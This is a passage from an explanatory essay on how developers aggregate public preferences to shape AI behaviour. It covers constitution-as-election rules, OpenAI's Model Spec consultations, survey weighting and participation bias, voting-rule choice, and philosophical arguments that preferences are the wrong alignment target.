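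*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes the process for lacking formal guarantees. It suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, where the candidates are values. Suppose 60% of people support ten principles about free expression, the other 40% support ten about protection from harm, and neither side supports any of the other's. Choosing the ten most popular principles selects only those about free expression. A proportional rule picks six about free expression and four about protection from harm. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives all twenty a score of zero, leaving only principles that both sides accept, if there are any. The proportional result looks fairest, but the model then has to resolve conflicts between the principles.

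The experiment had one small effect on a public product. Anthropic said in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. Anthropic decided which principle to adopt, so in this respect the participants were advisers.

#### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It said these had informed some revisions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), although the participants didn't yet reflect broad perspectives. In the larger exercise that August, about a third of participants lived in the US. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

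That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. If opinion on every pair of responses split 80 to 20, then 80% would be the highest possible score, and one judgment in five would still go against the Spec. If opinion split 95 to 5, the same score would mean that the ranker's choice differed from the majority's on about one pair in six. OpenAI also notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker, so its agreement with people may not come entirely from the Spec.

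Researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by people and some by a language model. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some and deferred or rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, the company declined to allow tailored political content and put off a decision on erotica, although participants had supported both. OpenAI reasonably defends the review on the grounds that participants judged single responses and weren't asked to consider risks such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a large scale. But this means participants supplied evidence and OpenAI made the decisions, even though it says no single institution should define how AI should behave. Participants also never saw the final proposals, so the company doesn't know whether they would have approved.

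#### From rankings to reasons

Hitzig and colleagues used the same study to find out why people preferred a response. After ranking the responses, participants rated criteria that a good answer might meet, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this", and could add their own. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for each response. If $n$ people gave a criterion an average rating of $\bar{s}$, a response that met it gained

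$$\bar{s}\; n^{1/4}$$

before the researchers rescaled the total. The fourth root makes extra raters count for less and less. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had added, so each of these had one rater. A person who added a criterion and rated it at 10 therefore contributed as much to the score as 16 people who gave another criterion an average of 5. If the researchers had simply added up the ratings, the 16 people would have counted eight times as much. Neither formula is obviously right, and a participant who knew about the fourth root would have had a good reason to add demands of her own.

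The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics and avoid moral comment, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality. The short list includes a criterion to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that such lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

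In a follow-up with 982 people, the scores predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A method can therefore represent a group much better than it represents most of its members. Publishing the full list of criteria at least lets others see what the short list leaves out. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar practice based on courts, which issue one binding decision but also publish dissenting opinions.

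### Decisions that no theorem settles

Halpern and colleagues note that a preference model has to generalize from the annotators to a wider population. Researchers can analyze mathematically how well it does this once someone has decided who belongs to that population. Suppose landlords use a model to write letters to their tenants. Annotators can say which letter is clearer, and the landlords will prefer whichever gets the rent paid soonest. The tenants never use the model, although the letters affect them most. Surveying the whole public would include some tenants but give them no more influence than people who have nothing to do with renting.

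#### Weighting people and groups

Having chosen a population, the developer has to deal with a sample that doesn't match it. Gârbacea says that preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing from survey research, with quotas during recruitment and weights afterwards. If group $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of the population and $S_g$ of the sample, each member gets the weight

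$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}.$$

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 20 of 1,000 participants. To give the group its proper share of influence, each of its members gets a weight of 10 and everybody else gets about 0.82. The estimates for the whole population are then only about as precise as those from an unweighted sample of 380 people. Each of the 20 also controls 1% of the result instead of 0.1%, and so has ten times as much to gain by exaggerating. Recruiting more members of the group is better than relying on large weights.

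Weighting can't represent people who are missing altogether, such as those who can't read English in OpenAI's study, or correct for opinions that affect who takes part. Suppose half the public wants a model to refuse some kind of request, and these people are half as likely as the others to join a study about AI. They will then make up only a third of the participants. If this happens equally in every age group, country and income bracket, the sample can match the census perfectly and still underrepresent their view. Outsiders can rarely check for such problems because the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, as Xu and colleagues report.

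A separate question is whether groups should have influence in proportion to their size. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority when a response particularly affects that minority. MaxMin-RLHF goes further and ignores group size. Supporters of equal votes can reply that people can be divided into groups in many ways, so whoever draws the boundaries decides who gets extra influence.

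#### Volunteers and missing votes

Open consultations can reach many more people than a paid survey, but they attract those who already care about the subject, and organized campaigns can join in. No one can read thousands of statements, so participants leave most of them without a vote. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) presents data from four consultations with over 90,000 participants and a million votes, or about 11 votes each. Researchers use models to predict how people would have voted on the statements they didn't vote on.

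Models that predict individual votes equally accurately can still give very different results for the group. Suppose 70 of 100 people support a statement. A model that predicts everyone will support it is right 70% of the time but misses all 30 opponents. A model that gets 15 supporters and 15 opponents wrong is also right 70% of the time, but it reports the correct split. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation* finds such differences in its experiments and recommends testing whether predicted votes preserve patterns of consensus and minority support. In a consultation with real authority, a poor prediction method could take votes away from people who participated.

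#### Choosing the rule

Asking people to vote on the voting rule doesn't settle which rule to use, because they may support whichever one helps their side. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the Borda count elects C and ranked pairs elects B. Thirteen voters prefer B to C, so if everyone knew the ballots, ranked pairs would win by 13 votes to 10. People could choose more impartially if they had to agree on a rule before seeing the questions, but a group that expects to be a permanent minority would still know which rules favor it.

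In practice, the developer chooses whose preferences count. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that deciding which values AI systems should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input", but in its own exercises it selected the prompts, participants and method of combining answers. Coyne sees an advantage in leaving some decisions to designers, because this makes clear who is responsible when a model does harm. On questions that deeply divide the public, a developer could keep that responsibility but still commit in advance to a published rule and have an outside body check that it follows the result.

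### Whether preferences are the right target

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that preferences are the wrong target, even with better sampling and voting. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences don't capture the full content of people's values and that some values can't be measured on one scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A good pharmacist, for instance, follows her profession's standards on safety, privacy and honest advice rather than handing over whatever most customers would like, and her customers are better off as a result.

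Some evidence suggests that choices and ratings conceal important differences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzes PRISM and finds that people who say they want truthfulness disagree about what makes something true. One user might mean agreement with scientific institutions and another agreement with a religious text. Both would rate truthfulness highly, and a developer could mistake their ratings for consensus.

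But people also disagree about the standards for a role. In one prompt that Hitzig and colleagues used, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short list of criteria, the model should keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some people would say that a good assistant helps parents express their own beliefs, and others that it should put the child's welfare first. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution's principles are themselves the product of combining people's preferences, and that someone must still resolve conflicts between them. Negotiation may change people's minds or lead to a compromise, but when it doesn't, the negotiators will need a voting rule.

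Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that alignment should consist in the fair treatment of claims. In their view, developers must be able to justify an AI system's behavior to the people it affects, including people with very different beliefs about what is valuable, so the right target is the set of principles that a fair process produces. This can give a different answer from maximizing welfare. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain one point of welfare from reading a false rumor about a man, and he would lose 500 points. Spreading the rumor would increase total welfare, but a principle that allowed it would be hard to justify to him.

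People can also exaggerate preferences more easily than claims. If the man says the rumor is false, others can ask for evidence, whereas nobody can check a rating of −10. A process based on reasons therefore has some protection against misreporting, but it also favors people who argue well and have time to take part. Its organizers still have to decide whom to invite and what to do when the participants can't agree. Surveys and comparisons would give them useful evidence of how a model affects people who don't take part, even if no number of preferences could decide the matter alone.
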